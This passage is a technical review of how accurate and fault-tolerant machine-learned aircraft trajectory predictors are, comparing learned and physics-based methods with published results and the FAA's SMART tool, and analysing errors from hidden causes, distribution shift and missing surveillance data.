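# Fault tolerance and security of machine-learned aircraft trajectory prediction

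## What trajectory predictors do and what fault tolerance means

Aircraft trajectory prediction means forecasting where an aircraft will be, at what altitude and at what time. Air traffic control depends on it, because a controller who clears one aircraft to climb through another's altitude needs to know where both will be a few minutes later. Software called a trajectory predictor does much of this forecasting. It takes in an aircraft's recent track, which is a series of positions, altitudes and speeds from radar or from the aircraft's own radio broadcasts. It usually also takes in a flight plan, a wind forecast and the aircraft type. It outputs a list of future positions, each with an altitude and a time.

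For decades trajectory predictors worked from equations of motion. More recently researchers have fitted them to recorded flights instead, and some air traffic tools now use machine learning. Such a model can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about a particular flight. The aircraft may do something unusual, a sensor may give a false reading, or somebody may have tampered with the data.

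### Uses by look-ahead time

How people use a forecast depends largely on its look-ahead time, which is how far into the future it predicts. The figures below are typical and vary between systems.

| Use | Typical look-ahead time | Purpose of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Safety nets | Under a minute to about 2 minutes | Warn that two aircraft are about to come too close |
| Conflict detection | Up to about 20 minutes | Find pairs of aircraft that need a change of course, speed or level |
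| Arrival sequencing | About 20 minutes to an hour | Set the landing order and the gaps between aircraft |
| Traffic-flow planning | Hours to days | Match the number of flights to the capacity of airspace and airports |

Safety nets are warning functions separate from normal control. On the ground, an alert function projects each track forward and warns the controller when two converge. In the cockpit, the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) estimates the time to closest approach from range and closing speed, and about 15 to 35 seconds before that point it tells the crew to climb or descend. Both use very simple extrapolation.

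Conflict detection compares forecasts pair by pair and flags any two aircraft predicted to come closer than the separation minimum, the smallest distance the rules allow between them. In much radar-controlled airspace, that is 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. An airliner at 450 knots covers 150 nautical miles in 20 minutes, so a one per cent error in its assumed speed puts its forecast position off by 1.5 nautical miles after that time.

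Arrival sequencing depends more on when an aircraft reaches the runway than on its exact path, because landings at a busy airport are often less than two minutes apart. Flow planners need to know how many aircraft will enter a piece of airspace in a given quarter of an hour. Independent errors in individual flight predictions partly cancel in that count, but errors that shift every prediction in the same direction, such as those caused by incorrect wind data, do not.

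### Physics-based and learned predictors

A physics-based predictor computes motion from equations, aircraft performance data, wind and the flight plan. One common form treats the aircraft as a point with mass and balances its energy:

(T − D) · V = m · g · (dh/dt) + m · V · (dV/dt)

Here T is thrust, D drag, V airspeed, m mass, g the acceleration of gravity and h altitude. The left side is the power that remains after overcoming drag, and the right side is the sum of the power used to climb and the power used to speed up. Given a thrust setting and a planned speed, the program solves for the rate of climb, moves the aircraft forward by a short time step, adds the wind, turns it where the flight plan turns, and repeats.

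Every quantity in the equation has a physical meaning, so an engineer who finds the forecast climb too steep can check the mass, the thrust and the wind one at a time. But the ground system lacks several of the inputs it needs and uses standard values in their place. It rarely has the aircraft's actual mass, it has to estimate the speed the crew will choose, and it cannot obtain the controller's next instruction in advance.

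Hashemi (2022), in *Novel Trajectory Prediction and Flight Dynamics Modelling and Control based on Robust*, a doctoral thesis centred on a small unmanned aircraft, criticises the physics-based options for trajectory prediction. The thesis argues that point-mass models suffer because mass and centre of gravity change in flight, and that kinematic models, which extrapolate motion without any forces, lack precision. In both cases, it says, uncertainty builds up along the forecast and the errors grow steeply. Hashemi concludes that models fitted to data do better, provided that there is enough data and that security is addressed. The thesis also holds that TCAS raises many false alarms because it works from the current position and a cautious zone around it, and that an accurate forecast could shrink that zone. Hashemi may be right, but TCAS is a safety net, where it is especially important to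 keep a method simple enough to check by hand.

Engineers fit the parameters of a learned predictor to recorded flights. The predictor has no explicit terms for drag or mass. It is closer to a record of habit, such as that most aircraft at a given place, height and speed have turned left. This record includes much that the equations of motion leave out, such as how local controllers usually line up arrivals. The drawbacks are that no single parameter means anything by itself and that no law of motion constrains what the model predicts for a flight unlike those on record.

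### Building a learned predictor

In *FlowATC*, Petit, Torun and colleagues (2026) describe a current trajectory model that predicts low-altitude traffic around San Francisco about two minutes ahead. They give enough detail to follow the process from raw data to forecast.

The recorded tracks come from ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast), in which an aircraft broadcasts the position it computes by satellite navigation. For 12 days in April 2026, the team queried a public feed every two seconds for broadcasts from aircraft within 60 nautical miles of a point on San Francisco Bay, and collected 21.5 million reports. Large airliners made up about 42 per cent of the aircraft and light general-aviation types about 32 per cent.

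Petit and colleagues then cleaned the data. They removed duplicate reports and started a new track wherever the reports stopped for more than 120 seconds or the call sign changed. They also removed stretches spent entirely on the ground and a few with impossible altitudes, more than 50 metres below sea level. These steps catch gross defects, but a position that was wrong but plausible would still enter the training data.

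They then converted latitude and longitude into metres east and north of San Francisco airport, which gives six numbers per report, three for position and three for velocity. For each number they subtracted the average and divided by the standard deviation, so that large values in metres would not outweigh small ones in metres per second. Because positions are still relative to the airport, the model can learn local structure, and it reproduces approach turns and holding patterns without being given charts of them. For the same reason, what it learns applies only to the Bay Area.

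The team cut the tracks into overlapping windows of 86 reports, 43 for the past and 43 for the future. Reports arrive irregularly, every three seconds on average, so the future half lasts 128 seconds on average and between 95 and 165 seconds in the middle 80 per cent of cases. The team based the two-minute horizon on conversations with pilots. Of about 1.35 million windows, 1.15 million were used for training and 63,016 for the final test. No aircraft appears in both sets, so the model cannot score well by having trained on the same flight. However, both sets come from the same 12 days, with the same weather and runways in use.

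Training is a regression problem. Write X for the observed past and Y for the future that followed. The plainest approach looks for the function f that makes the average squared distance between forecast and fact as small as possible:

minimise E‖f(X) − Y‖², which gives f(X) = E[Y | X]

E is an average over flights, and the quantity inside it is the training loss. By a standard result, shown on the right, the best possible f returns the average of all the futures that have followed the past X. If half of the aircraft arriving at some point turn left and half fly straight on, the average path runs between the two, where no aircraft goes. Petit and colleagues point out that a larger model does not help, because it comes closer to the same average.

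They avoid this with a technique called flow matching. During training, they take a real future Y and a block of random noise Z of the same size, and mix the two in a random proportion t, as (1 − t)Z + tY. The model receives the mixture, t and the observed past, and learns to predict Y − Z, the direction from the noise to the real future. The loss is again a squared error, so the model still averages, but it averages directions at each mixture instead of whole paths. To make a forecast, the program starts from fresh noise and follows the model's directions in 20 small steps to produce a complete path. Different noise leads to different paths, some turning left and some going straight, so 20 or 50 draws give a spread of possible futures.

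FlowATC predicts all 43 future points together. The other usual design predicts only the next point, adds it to the input as if it had been observed, and runs again. Hashemi's models suit the second design because each takes one record of latitude, longitude, altitude, speed and time, and returns a later latitude, longitude, altitude and time. To predict further ahead, a user would have to feed the output back in and supply the missing speed. Feeding predictions back lets a forecast run to any length, but an error in the first step becomes part of the input to the second. A model that predicts the whole path at once avoids this, but is trained for only one span of time.

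### How accurate FlowATC is

The largest version's headline average horizontal error is 307 metres over the two minutes, but this is a best-of-20 figure. The evaluation draws 20 paths and scores only the one closest to the path the aircraft actually flew. A controller cannot make that choice, because it requires knowing the future. The table also gives single-forecast figures and includes two simpler methods for comparison. One assumes that the aircraft holds its last speed and direction, and the other is a recurrent network (a model that reads the track point by point) that outputs one path.

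| Model | Average error, one forecast | Average error, best of 20 | Error at the last point, one forecast | Error at the last point, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1,344 m | same | 3,480 m | same |
| Recurrent network, 1.5 million parameters | 1,305 m | same | 2,749 m | same |
| FlowATC, 1.5 million parameters | 1,314 m | 391 m | 3,148 m | 686 m |
| FlowATC, 20.7 million parameters | 903 m | 307 m | 2,157 m | 577 m |

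A single forecast from the large model ends about 1.2 nautical miles from the aircraft's true position on average. Averaged over the forecast window, the small model is barely more accurate than assuming that the aircraft flies straight on at constant velocity. This casts some doubt on Hashemi's unqualified view that learned predictors do better than physics-based methods. However, constant velocity is the crudest of those methods, and a full performance model with a flight plan might have done better or worse.

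Petit and colleagues want a probability for each place where the aircraft might be, rather than a single path, as an input to estimates of conflict risk. The model estimates these probabilities rather well. In 2,329 passages through 28 places where traffic divides, the large model put 32.2 per cent of its forecasts on the straight-ahead course, and 32.9 per cent of the aircraft flew straight ahead. The range of turns that should have held 80 per cent of the outcomes held 81 per cent, and the range that should have held 95 per cent held 92. The model is therefore slightly overconfident about rare manoeuvres, which are the ones a safety engineer worries about. In a random sample of 40 test forecasts, two missed the actual path altogether.

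The model uses only past positions and velocities. The team lists flight plans, weather and controllers' instructions as later additions. Computing speed also limits the model. On one graphics card of the type the team used, the large version can refresh forecasts for about 20 aircraft at every ADS-B update, and the small version for about 150.

### Learned prediction in service

FlowATC is a research project. The most prominent deployment of machine learning for air traffic forecasts in 2026 works at long look-ahead times. On 21 September the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, began limited use of a platform called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) around Washington. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, it combines about 200 data streams, including weather,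 flight paths and controller staffing, to plan hours, days or weeks ahead. Its purpose is to cut delays and cancellations, and the FAA does not present it as a safety tool.

People review the system's output before it affects any aircraft. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington study the system's data and send recommendations to the national command center in Virginia, which passes them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to act. Controllers remain responsible for separation. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026) reports that airlines can also decline a suggested route. Delta told the newspaper that facilities in the Atlanta area had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations, but this count does not show whether the forecasts behind those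 50 were right.

The FAA extended SMART to the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions in October. On 10 November, 50 days after the system was first used, the agency announced an extension to all 22 of its en-route centres, which handle high-altitude traffic. On 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress had asked the agency to suspend the system until it answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They also asked for details of a planned 90-day evaluation period and of the standards SMART would have to meet before going nationwide. AVweb notes that the November announcement did not address their questions about testing and training. In *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, Davis reports officials as saying that phased operational testing, training and assessments came before the expansion, but gives no results from them.

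The public figures do not show how accurate SMART's forecasts are. The FAA credits SMART with rerouting about 180 flights by early November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. Those savings came from suggestions that people accepted, and they could be real even if the underlying predictions were mediocre. CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026) quotes the agency's administrator, Bryan Bedford, as saying in May, before the FAA had picked a supplier, that prototypes from Thales, Palantir and Air Space Intelligence all represented the airspace "at about a 96% confidence level". He did not say what the figure measured. It might be the share of flights within some distance of their forecast, the number of aircraft in a sector, or something else, and nobody can check it or compare it with another system without knowing the quantity, the margin and the look-ahead time.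 Davis describes SMART as predictive machine learning, as opposed to the generative kind behind chatbots. None of these accounts describes the model or gives its position errors, so it is unclear how far SMART contains a learned trajectory predictor like FlowATC, which forecasts a path for each aircraft.

In Europe, several suppliers and air traffic organisations have shown comparable tools. *Key takeaways from FLY AI 2026 event at Innovation Hub of Eurocontrol* (Corry, 2026) lists a flight predictor from the Spanish company Indra and a program from Italy's Leonardo that balances demand against airspace capacity, both on display at a meeting near Paris in November. Corry describes lessons from live operations only in general terms and does not make clear which of the tools are in daily use.

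### Fault, error, failure

Engineers who study dependable computing distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A fault causes an error, which is a wrong internal state of the system. A failure is wrong service to the user.

If a receiver stamps an aircraft's reports five seconds late, the timing defect is the fault. For an aircraft flying at 450 knots, the tracking software then stores a position about 0.6 nautical miles behind the true one, and that stored position is the error. If the predictor then outputs a path too inaccurate for its users to accept, it has failed. The error might do no harm if a good report from another receiver overwrites it in time. The predictor's failure is in turn a fault in the input to the conflict-detection software downstream.

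A fault in a learned predictor may come from the choice of training data. A model trained on records without thunderstorms has a fault from its first day in service, although no component has broken and the fault causes no errors until a storm arrives.

Failure is harder to define because it depends on what counts as acceptable service. Two of the 40 FlowATC forecasts missed the actual path. These misses may not matter if the requirement is an average error below one kilometre, but each is a failure if the true path must always lie inside the forecast spread. Research papers on trajectory prediction mostly report averages without specifying a requirement, which is reasonable for research but doesn't help someone who has to decide whether the system works.

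The trajectory literature also uses "error" differently from the fault-tolerance literature. A "prediction error" is the distance between the forecast and actual positions. It can be large even when the equipment and data have no faults, for instance when a controller gives an instruction that the predictor could not have accounted for.

### Tolerance of what?

Fault tolerance is the ability to keep delivering acceptable service despite a stated set of faults, so a system is fault-tolerant only with respect to those faults. A classic arrangement runs several copies of a component and takes a majority vote. With 2f + 1 copies, the vote gives the right answer as long as no more than f of them are wrong, so three copies tolerate one wrong copy and five tolerate two. Adding copies raises f, but the result can still be wrong if the voter fails or all the copies share a mistake.

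A claim of fault tolerance has to name the faults and how many of them may occur together. For example, in one FlowATC experiment, Petit and colleagues imitated a shorter history by replacing the older part of the observed track with repeats of a single report. With about half of the 43 points left, the error at the last forecast point (best of five forecasts) rose by less than 5 per cent. With two points left, it was 2.6 times as large. This is decent evidence that the model tolerates moderately short tracks, but it is no evidence of how the model handles a full-length track with wrong positions in it.

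Since the list of possible faults has no end, "completely fault-tolerant" describes no real system, whether learned, physics-based or human.

Safety, as used here, concerns accidental causes of faults, such as a worn component, a software bug or an unexpected wind, while security concerns deliberate ones. Either can produce the same false position, and the software downstream cannot always distinguish them. Accidental faults have rates, so an engineer can argue that two independent units will rarely fail in the same second. But an attacker can choose the moment and search for the rare input that does the most damage, so a low failure rate on ordinary data offers little protection against attacks.

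### The 2020 claim

The phrase "not completely fault-tolerant" comes from an article that Hashemi published in the journal *Aerospace* in 2020 with Ruxandra Botez and Teodor Lucian Grigorie, and reprinted as a chapter of the 2022 thesis. They wrote that predictors fitted to data had been found not to be completely fault-tolerant and might create security issues for air transport. The sentence ends a review of earlier work but has no citation, and the article never defines the term. Read literally, the claim is true of every predictor ever built, so it has very little content.

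The experiments that follow are narrower. The three researchers trained six models on records of 1,676 flights from the FAA's traffic-flow system, then made small changes to the input records that were designed to cause large errors in the predictions. All six models were vulnerable. This is evidence about security against one kind of attack, by someone who can change the data that reaches the model. The researchers did not test a stuck altimeter, a gap in reception or a delayed message. They did generate records with random noise, the closest the article comes to an ordinary sensor fault, but used them only to show that the deliberately altered records have a different statistical signature. The article gives no figure for how much the noise degraded the forecasts.

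The abstract goes further and warns that such attacks could lead to deliberate collisions. The experiments do not test this either. They measure changes in a model's output, and the introduction excludes the performance of collision-avoidance systems that rely on such predictors from the paper's aims.

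## Prediction errors when the input data are correct

A learned predictor can receive a perfectly accurate track and still forecast a position several miles from where the aircraft ends up. This can happen because the track lacks information that determines what the aircraft will do next, or because the flight is unlike those in the training data. Missing information also causes errors in physics-based predictors, so it is a disadvantage of learned predictors only if they handle it less well.

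### Hidden causes

*Data-driven methodology for uncertainty quantification of aircraft trajectory predictions* (Muñoz Hernández, Polaina Morales and colleagues, 2022) sorts the causes of uncertainty into four groups: how the crew and airline intend to fly, how the individual aircraft performs, the starting conditions (including mass and take-off time), and the weather. Position reports contain little direct information about most of these.

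Mass matters most in a climb. At constant speed, the energy equation from the previous section reduces to

dh/dt = (T − D) · V / (m · g)

With the same thrust, drag and speed, an aircraft that is 10 per cent heavier climbs about 9 per cent more slowly, for example at 1,820 feet per minute instead of 2,000. After five minutes it is about 900 feet lower. The real gap is somewhat larger because extra weight also adds drag. A model can infer some of this difference from the recent track if the aircraft is already climbing, but almost none of it while the aircraft is still level. Better data are hard to get because airlines tend to keep performance records confidential. Muñoz Hernández and colleagues had no onboard recordings, so they left errors in mass and performance out of their analysis.

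Rudnyk, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2019), in *Trajectory Prediction Sensitivity Analysis Using Monte Carlo Simulations Based on Inputs' Distributions*, measured how much several other hidden causes affect prediction error. They used a week of radar data from the Maastricht control centre, along with weather forecasts and the instructions controllers had entered, to work out how often each speed, climb rate, wind error and instruction occurs. They then simulated 10,000 flights for each of two weight classes, drawing the inputs from those distributions, and compared each flight with the forecast of a physics-based predictor that used average values. In forecasts 20 minutes ahead for medium-weight aircraft in cruise, the crew's choice of speed accounted for about 40 per cent of the variance in along-track error (how far ahead of or behind its forecast position the aircraft is), and errors in the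 forecast wind accounted for about a third.

A track contains some information about the wind, because wind affects ground speed, but only about the wind at the aircraft's present height and along its present heading. If an aircraft with a 40-knot tailwind turns through 90 degrees, it loses about 40 knots of ground speed, and its earlier track doesn't show whether it will turn.

Controllers' instructions are even harder to anticipate. In an example from Rudnyk and colleagues, a controller holds an aircraft at 10,000 feet for five minutes, but the prediction is for an unbroken climb at a slightly higher speed. After 20 minutes, the predicted position is 15.2 nautical miles ahead of the aircraft, compared with 8.8 nautical miles without the level-off. The level-off increases the error because air is thinner at higher altitudes, so an aircraft flying at the same indicated airspeed moves faster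 over the ground.

Even the runway direction can be uncertain. Muñoz Hernández and colleagues trained three classifiers to estimate it for flights at Madrid. On test data, the classifiers were right for 86 to 95 per cent of arrivals but only 62 to 67 per cent of departures.

Giving the model more inputs reduces some errors but not others. In *Quantifying Accuracy and Uncertainty in Data-Driven Flight Trajectory Predictions*, Graas, Sun and Hoekstra (2021) fitted a learned predictor to about 10,000 arrivals at Amsterdam Schiphol. Adding flight plans to the ADS-B tracks reduced the along-track error and the model's estimated uncertainty. It made almost no difference to the sideways error, which rose rapidly below about 7,000 feet, where controllers steer aircraft individually towards the runway. Weather data improved accuracy but did not reduce the estimated uncertainty. Those data came from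 ERA5, which Muñoz Hernández and colleagues describe as a reconstruction of past weather, so a live predictor using forecasts would probably gain less. Adding the aircraft's weight class and the type of airline left the errors about the same and increased the estimated uncertainty by a third.

### Averages of different futures

Two flights with identical past tracks can therefore have different futures. The previous section showed that training on squared error makes a predictor return the average of those futures. Splitting the error into two parts shows how much of it a better model could remove. With X for the observed past, Y for the future and f for the predictor, as before,

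E‖Y − f(X)‖² = E‖Y − E[Y | X]‖² + E‖E[Y | X] − f(X)‖²

The last term is the distance between the model and the best possible model with the same inputs. More training data and a better design can reduce it. The term before it is the variation among flights with the same history, which no model can reduce without new information.

Training a model to minimise mean squared error can favour a forecast that is never right. Suppose an aircraft is equally likely to be at either of two points 8 nautical miles apart. A forecast halfway between them is always 4 miles off, so its mean squared error is 16. A forecast that always picks the same one of the two points is exactly right half the time and 8 miles off otherwise, so its mean squared error is 32. The average distance error, which most research papers report, does not distinguish between the two forecasts because it is 4 miles for both.

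The problem is usually harder to notice than it is with an even split. If only one aircraft in ten takes the turn, the averaged forecast lies 0.8 miles from the usual position and 7.2 miles from the position of an aircraft that turns. On the display, it looks like a sensible forecast of the usual course, shifted slightly to one side. Users of a model that generates several possible paths, such as FlowATC, must instead decide how to respond to a turn that appears in two paths out of 20.

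### How errors grow with look-ahead time

A small error in direction or climb rate becomes a large error in position if it lasts. At 480 knots an aircraft covers 80 nautical miles in 10 minutes. If the forecast track is wrong by 1 degree, the lateral error at that point is

80 × sin 1° ≈ 1.4 nautical miles

If the forecast climb rate is wrong by 300 feet per minute, the altitude error after 5 minutes is 1,500 feet, which exceeds a vertical separation minimum of 1,000 feet. The lateral error would take about 36 minutes to reach a horizontal minimum of 5 miles.

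These errors grow in proportion to time. An error in the rate of turn makes the position error grow faster, because the error in direction keeps increasing. A discrepancy of 0.1 degrees per minute produces a lateral error of about 0.7 miles after 10 minutes and 2.8 miles after 20. In simulations by Rudnyk and colleagues, the root-mean-square along-track error for medium-weight aircraft in cruise rose roughly in proportion to time, from 1.1 miles at 5 minutes to 4.2 miles at 20. In a climb, where altitude errors feed into speed errors, it rose faster than in proportion to time, from 1.5 to 8.2 miles.

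Predictors that take their own output as the next input have a further problem. Let b be the new error that each step adds, and a the factor by which a step multiplies the error already present. If all the errors point the same way, the error after n steps is

e = b · (1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹)

Suppose a model predicts 10 minutes ahead in 20 steps of 30 seconds, adding 50 metres of new error at each step. If the existing error carries over unchanged from one step to the next, the total is 1,000 metres. If each step multiplies the existing error by 1.1, the total is about 2,860 metres, and if each step multiplies it by 0.9, only about 440. The total therefore depends heavily on whether the model amplifies or corrects its earlier errors. Amplification is a real danger for a learned predictor, because it was trained on tracks that aircraft flew but must continue from its own predictions. As these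 drift away from the training data, the new error at each step may grow as well.

Prediction errors can also shrink as a forecast advances. *A Neural ODE Approach to Aircraft Flight Dynamics Modelling* (Jarry, Dalmau and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of the Airbus A320's vertical motion and speed that advances in four-second steps, each starting from the result of the last. Over complete flights, which averaged about 1,700 steps, the mean altitude error was only 62 metres. This is probably because the model also received, at every step, the altitude that the crew had selected on the autopilot, which corrects a forecast that drifts. A live predictor has no access to future selections. Published routes can have a similar effect. Graas and colleagues found that the uncertainty in their Schiphol forecasts first grew and then shrank as aircraft descended towards 10,000 feet, because many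 routes converge there on a common point before the approach.

Petit and colleagues compare FlowATC with a recurrent network that feeds its predictions back as input for 43 steps. But the network outputs something like an average, whereas FlowATC outputs a random draw, so comparing their errors does not isolate the effect of feedback. A fair test would compare two models that differ only in whether they feed their predictions back.

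### Flights unlike the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the flights a model was trained on and the flights it is used to predict. The difference can be in the inputs, in the trajectories that follow them, or in both.

A new arrival route changes the inputs, since aircraft appear at places and on headings that are rare in the records. An airspace closure can be harder to detect, because an aircraft's track looks like thousands of earlier ones until the detour begins. Until then, a learned predictor that uses only past positions will keep forecasting flight straight through the closed area, and a check that looks only for unfamiliar inputs will miss the error. A physics-based predictor with an up-to-date flight plan predicts the detour correctly from the start, as might a learned predictor that takes the plan as an input.

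Unusual weather and emergencies cause both kinds of change. Crews steer around thunderstorms in directions that depend on where the storms are that day. After a loss of cabin pressure, a crew descends rapidly from a point where nearly every recorded flight stayed level. By the same calculation as in the previous example, a handful of such descents among many thousands of level flights barely changes the average forecast.

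Rare aircraft types have too few records for a model to learn from. Rudnyk and colleagues used a week of data in which the ten most common medium-weight types made up 88 per cent of the flights in that class, and the other 68 types made up the rest. They left out light aircraft because the data contained only 427 such flights, spread across 27 types.

Learned predictors are particularly sensitive to a change of place. Prutsch, Schinagl and Possegger (2026) measure this most clearly in *ASCENT*. Their model takes 11 seconds of track and outputs five possible paths for the next two minutes. They trained it on 111 days of traffic within 5 kilometres of the runway at Pittsburgh-Butler, an airport without a control tower, then tested it on a second dataset from the same airport with a wider radius. For comparison, they also trained it on part of the wider dataset and tested it on the rest, which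 covers different dates. The ranges in the table come from two test sets, and the ASCENT figures count only the best of the five paths.

| Training tracks | Test tracks | Average error | Error at the last point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider area | Wider area, other dates | 0.32–0.36 km | 0.56–0.60 km |
| Near the runway | Wider area | 0.64–0.69 km | 1.19–1.25 km |
| Near the runway | Near the runway | 0.33–0.36 km | 0.58–0.60 km |
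| None (constant velocity) | Wider area | 1.77–1.83 km | 3.80–3.91 km |

The error about doubled when the test included places missing from the training data. The model trained on distant tracks predicted them as well as it predicted tracks near the runway, so distant tracks are not inherently harder. The different dates added little error. The figures for the wider area combine near and distant tracks, so the error on the distant ones must be higher than the average. If half the test tracks were distant, for instance, their average error would be about 1 kilometre. Because the wider dataset extends the smaller one, the two may share some flights, which would make the near-runway model look better than it is.

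This is a mild shift of a few kilometres at one airport, and ASCENT still did much better than constant velocity, although it was allowed five attempts and constant velocity only one. Testing a model at an airport it was not trained on would be harsher. Prutsch and colleagues trained and tested separate versions at a second airport, but did not test a model from one airport at the other. They acknowledge that ASCENT learns the runway's location from its training data and would need further training for use elsewhere.

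Removing the location from the inputs would make a model more portable, but when Prutsch and colleagues did so, the error at the last point rose from 0.60 to 0.98 kilometres.

A compromise is to describe each aircraft relative to the published route. *Predicting aircraft trajectory uncertainties for terminal airspace design evaluation* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2023) replaces raw coordinates with quantities such as the distance left to fly, the height above the runway and the distance to the nearest waypoint. Planners can apply the model to a route that no aircraft has yet flown. However, it estimates how widely traffic will spread around a route, which is easier than forecasting what one aircraft will do. *Learning to Land Anywhere* (2025) trains a model first on an airport with plentiful data and then on a small amount of data from Dublin. It describes tracks by direction and ground speed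 instead of latitude and longitude, to keep the model from carrying the first airport's geometry over to the second. This model is meant to generate realistic tracks, so it does not forecast individual flights either.

### Low average error and misplaced confidence

An average error mostly reflects the most common kind of flying, which is usually the easiest to predict. In the A320 test by Jarry and colleagues, the mean altitude error was 62 metres (about 200 feet) overall, but 9 metres in level flight, 93 in climb and 182 in descent. These figures imply that nearly 60 per cent of the data points came from level flight. In descent, the standard deviation of the altitude error was 302 metres (about 990 feet), almost the whole vertical separation minimum.

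Published worst cases can be misleading too. Rudnyk and colleagues report errors of up to 18 nautical miles along the track and nearly 13,000 feet in altitude at 20 minutes, but these maxima exclude outliers, which make up 1.85 per cent of the data on average. There are good statistical reasons to exclude them, but a tool that makes thousands of forecasts a day would produce dozens of such outliers, and some may be important forecasts.

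A large error is more dangerous when the model gives a narrow margin of uncertainty with it. Petit and colleagues tested for this combination by taking the negative logarithm of the probability density their model gave to the aircraft's true position, so lower scores are better. The large version of FlowATC had a lower average error than the small one but a worse score at the end of the two minutes (20.2 against 18.1), which means that the density at the true position was typically about eight times lower. The logarithm penalises confident misses severely, so a small number of them could account for much of the difference. Someone who compared the two models on average error alone would choose the large one, although its margins are less reliable.

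Prutsch and colleagues show the same kind of failure in a single departure. They compared ASCENT with another model that also predicts several possible paths. All of the other model's paths followed the airport's usual traffic pattern, but the aircraft did not. Agreement among a model's predicted paths is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

Some methods cannot signal certain kinds of shift at all. Graas and colleagues used Gaussian process regression, which forecasts from similar past cases and gives a margin with each forecast. Once the model's settings are fixed, the variance of the forecast is

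Σ = K(X*, X*) − K(X*, X) · K(X, X)⁻¹ · K(X, X*)

Here X stands for the training inputs, X* for the new input and K for a measure of similarity between inputs. The variance is usefully large when the new input resembles nothing in the training set. But the formula does not include the outcomes of past flights. On the day an airspace closure takes effect, the inputs still resemble the training inputs, so the margin stays narrow even though aircraft may no longer fly the predicted course.

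### Comparison with physics-based predictors

These results don't prove that learned predictors are worse than physics-based ones. Rudnyk and colleagues found errors of many miles with a physics-based predictor. Its equations were correct, because the simulated flights followed the same equations, and missing inputs caused all the error.

Rudnyk and colleagues also measured how much the predictions improved with better inputs. They first ran the predictor with a standard atmosphere and standard values from BADA (Base of Aircraft Data), the performance model of the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol. They then ran it with average values from recorded flights, and finally with the speeds each crew had selected. The table gives the typical along-track error, in nautical miles, for medium-weight aircraft 20 minutes ahead.

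| Inputs | Climb | Cruise | Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard values | 10.6 | 4.7 | 13.7 |
| Averages from recorded flights | 8.2 | 4.2 | 9.2 |
| Recorded averages and selected speeds | 7.4 | 3.0 | 9.3 |

Using recorded averages cut the descent error by a third without any machine learning. So some of the advantage of learned predictors may come from their use of local data, which a physics-based predictor can use too. Knowing the selected speeds improved predictions in cruise but not in descent, where interruptions by controllers are the main source of error.

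Jarry and colleagues compared their learned A320 model with a trajectory program built on BADA. They used 5,000 flights for training and 500 for testing, all recorded on nine aircraft of one airline. The learned model had the lower mean altitude error in every phase.

| Phase | Learned model | BADA-based program |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | 93 m | 215 m |
| Level flight | 9 m | 12 m |
| Descent | 182 m | 560 m |
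| All phases | 62 m | 167 m |

The learned model's average error was clearly lower, but the test conditions were unusual. Both programs received the recorded wind and the crew's recorded settings for speed, altitude, flaps and landing gear throughout the flight. This removed most of the hidden causes of error, so the test mainly compared how well the programs reproduce the aircraft's response. The learned model also had the advantage of being trained on the same airline's fleet, while BADA describes factory-new aircraft. In descent, the BADA-based program predicted altitudes that were on average 510 metres too low. Local calibration might remove this bias but would probably not close the gap between the programs, because the spread of the BADA-based program's errors around the bias was two and a half times as large as the learned model's.

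The evidence suggests that learned predictors often have lower average error than physics-based ones on flights like those they trained on. It does not show which kind makes worse errors on unusual flights. A physics-based predictor has some protection on such flights because its equations apply equally well at a new airport or on a new route, if it has the right route and performance data.

### Physics-informed models

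Physics-informed models are an attempt to get both benefits, by building known equations into a learned predictor. The A320 model is one of these. It is a neural differential equation, in which neural networks supply rates of change and a solver adds them up step by step. Its state consists of altitude, distance flown, airspeed, mass and flight path angle (the angle of climb or descent). Fixed equations convert these into vertical speed and ground speed:

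vertical speed = V · sin γ

ground speed = V − headwind

Here V is airspeed and γ is the flight path angle. Neural networks estimate the fuel flow and how quickly V and γ change. The solver then advances the state by four seconds, and the process repeats.

The fixed equations guarantee a self-consistent forecast. Altitude cannot jump, and an aircraft with a climb angle of zero cannot gain height. But no equation limits the networks to accelerations and climb angles that the engines can sustain. Jarry and colleagues warn that unrealistic behaviour may arise under unusual control inputs or outside the training data, and suggest stronger physical constraints as a remedy. Their test does not show how often this would happen, because it used two aircraft that were absent from the training set but of the same type and airline as the aircraft in it, and it included no new kinds of flying.

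ASCENT offers some indirect evidence, because it also has simple physics built in. It predicts speed and two angles and calculates positions from them. This lowered its error at the last point from 0.60 to 0.58 kilometres and did not change the average error. With the same design, the error doubled on traffic from outside the training area. Keeping the predicted motion consistent did not prevent this, because the difficulty was in predicting where the aircraft were going.

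Stronger constraints would probably help with some failures. A limit on climb rate, calculated from maximum thrust and the lowest plausible mass, would rule out climbs that no A320 could make. It would do very little for errors with hidden causes, since an aircraft that may turn left or fly straight on could physically do either.

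## Faulty, late and missing surveillance data

Surveillance data can be wrong without any tampering. Receivers miss messages, networks delay them, and instruments stick or drift. A trajectory predictor often magnifies the resulting errors, because it has to work out an aircraft's speed and direction as well as its position.

The simplest defence is a range check, which rejects values outside fixed limits, such as an altitude above 60,000 feet or a ground speed above 700 knots. It misses most accidental faults, because they produce values that some aircraft could really have.

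### Accidental faults and their effect on a forecast

When a message goes missing, the predictor receives nothing and a range check has nothing to test. *Unlocking air traffic flow prediction through microscopic aircraft-state modeling* (2026) gives figures for a dataset sampled every four seconds, in which only 0.0381 per cent of ADS-B records were missing. Nearly 91 per cent of these were isolated, about 8 per cent came in pairs and 0.75 per cent in runs of three. The researchers filled each hole by repeating the aircraft's last valid state. At the end of a run of three, that state is 12 seconds old. An aircraft at 480 knots covers 8 nautical miles per minute, so the filled-in position is behind the aircraft by

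8 × 12/60 = 1.6 nautical miles

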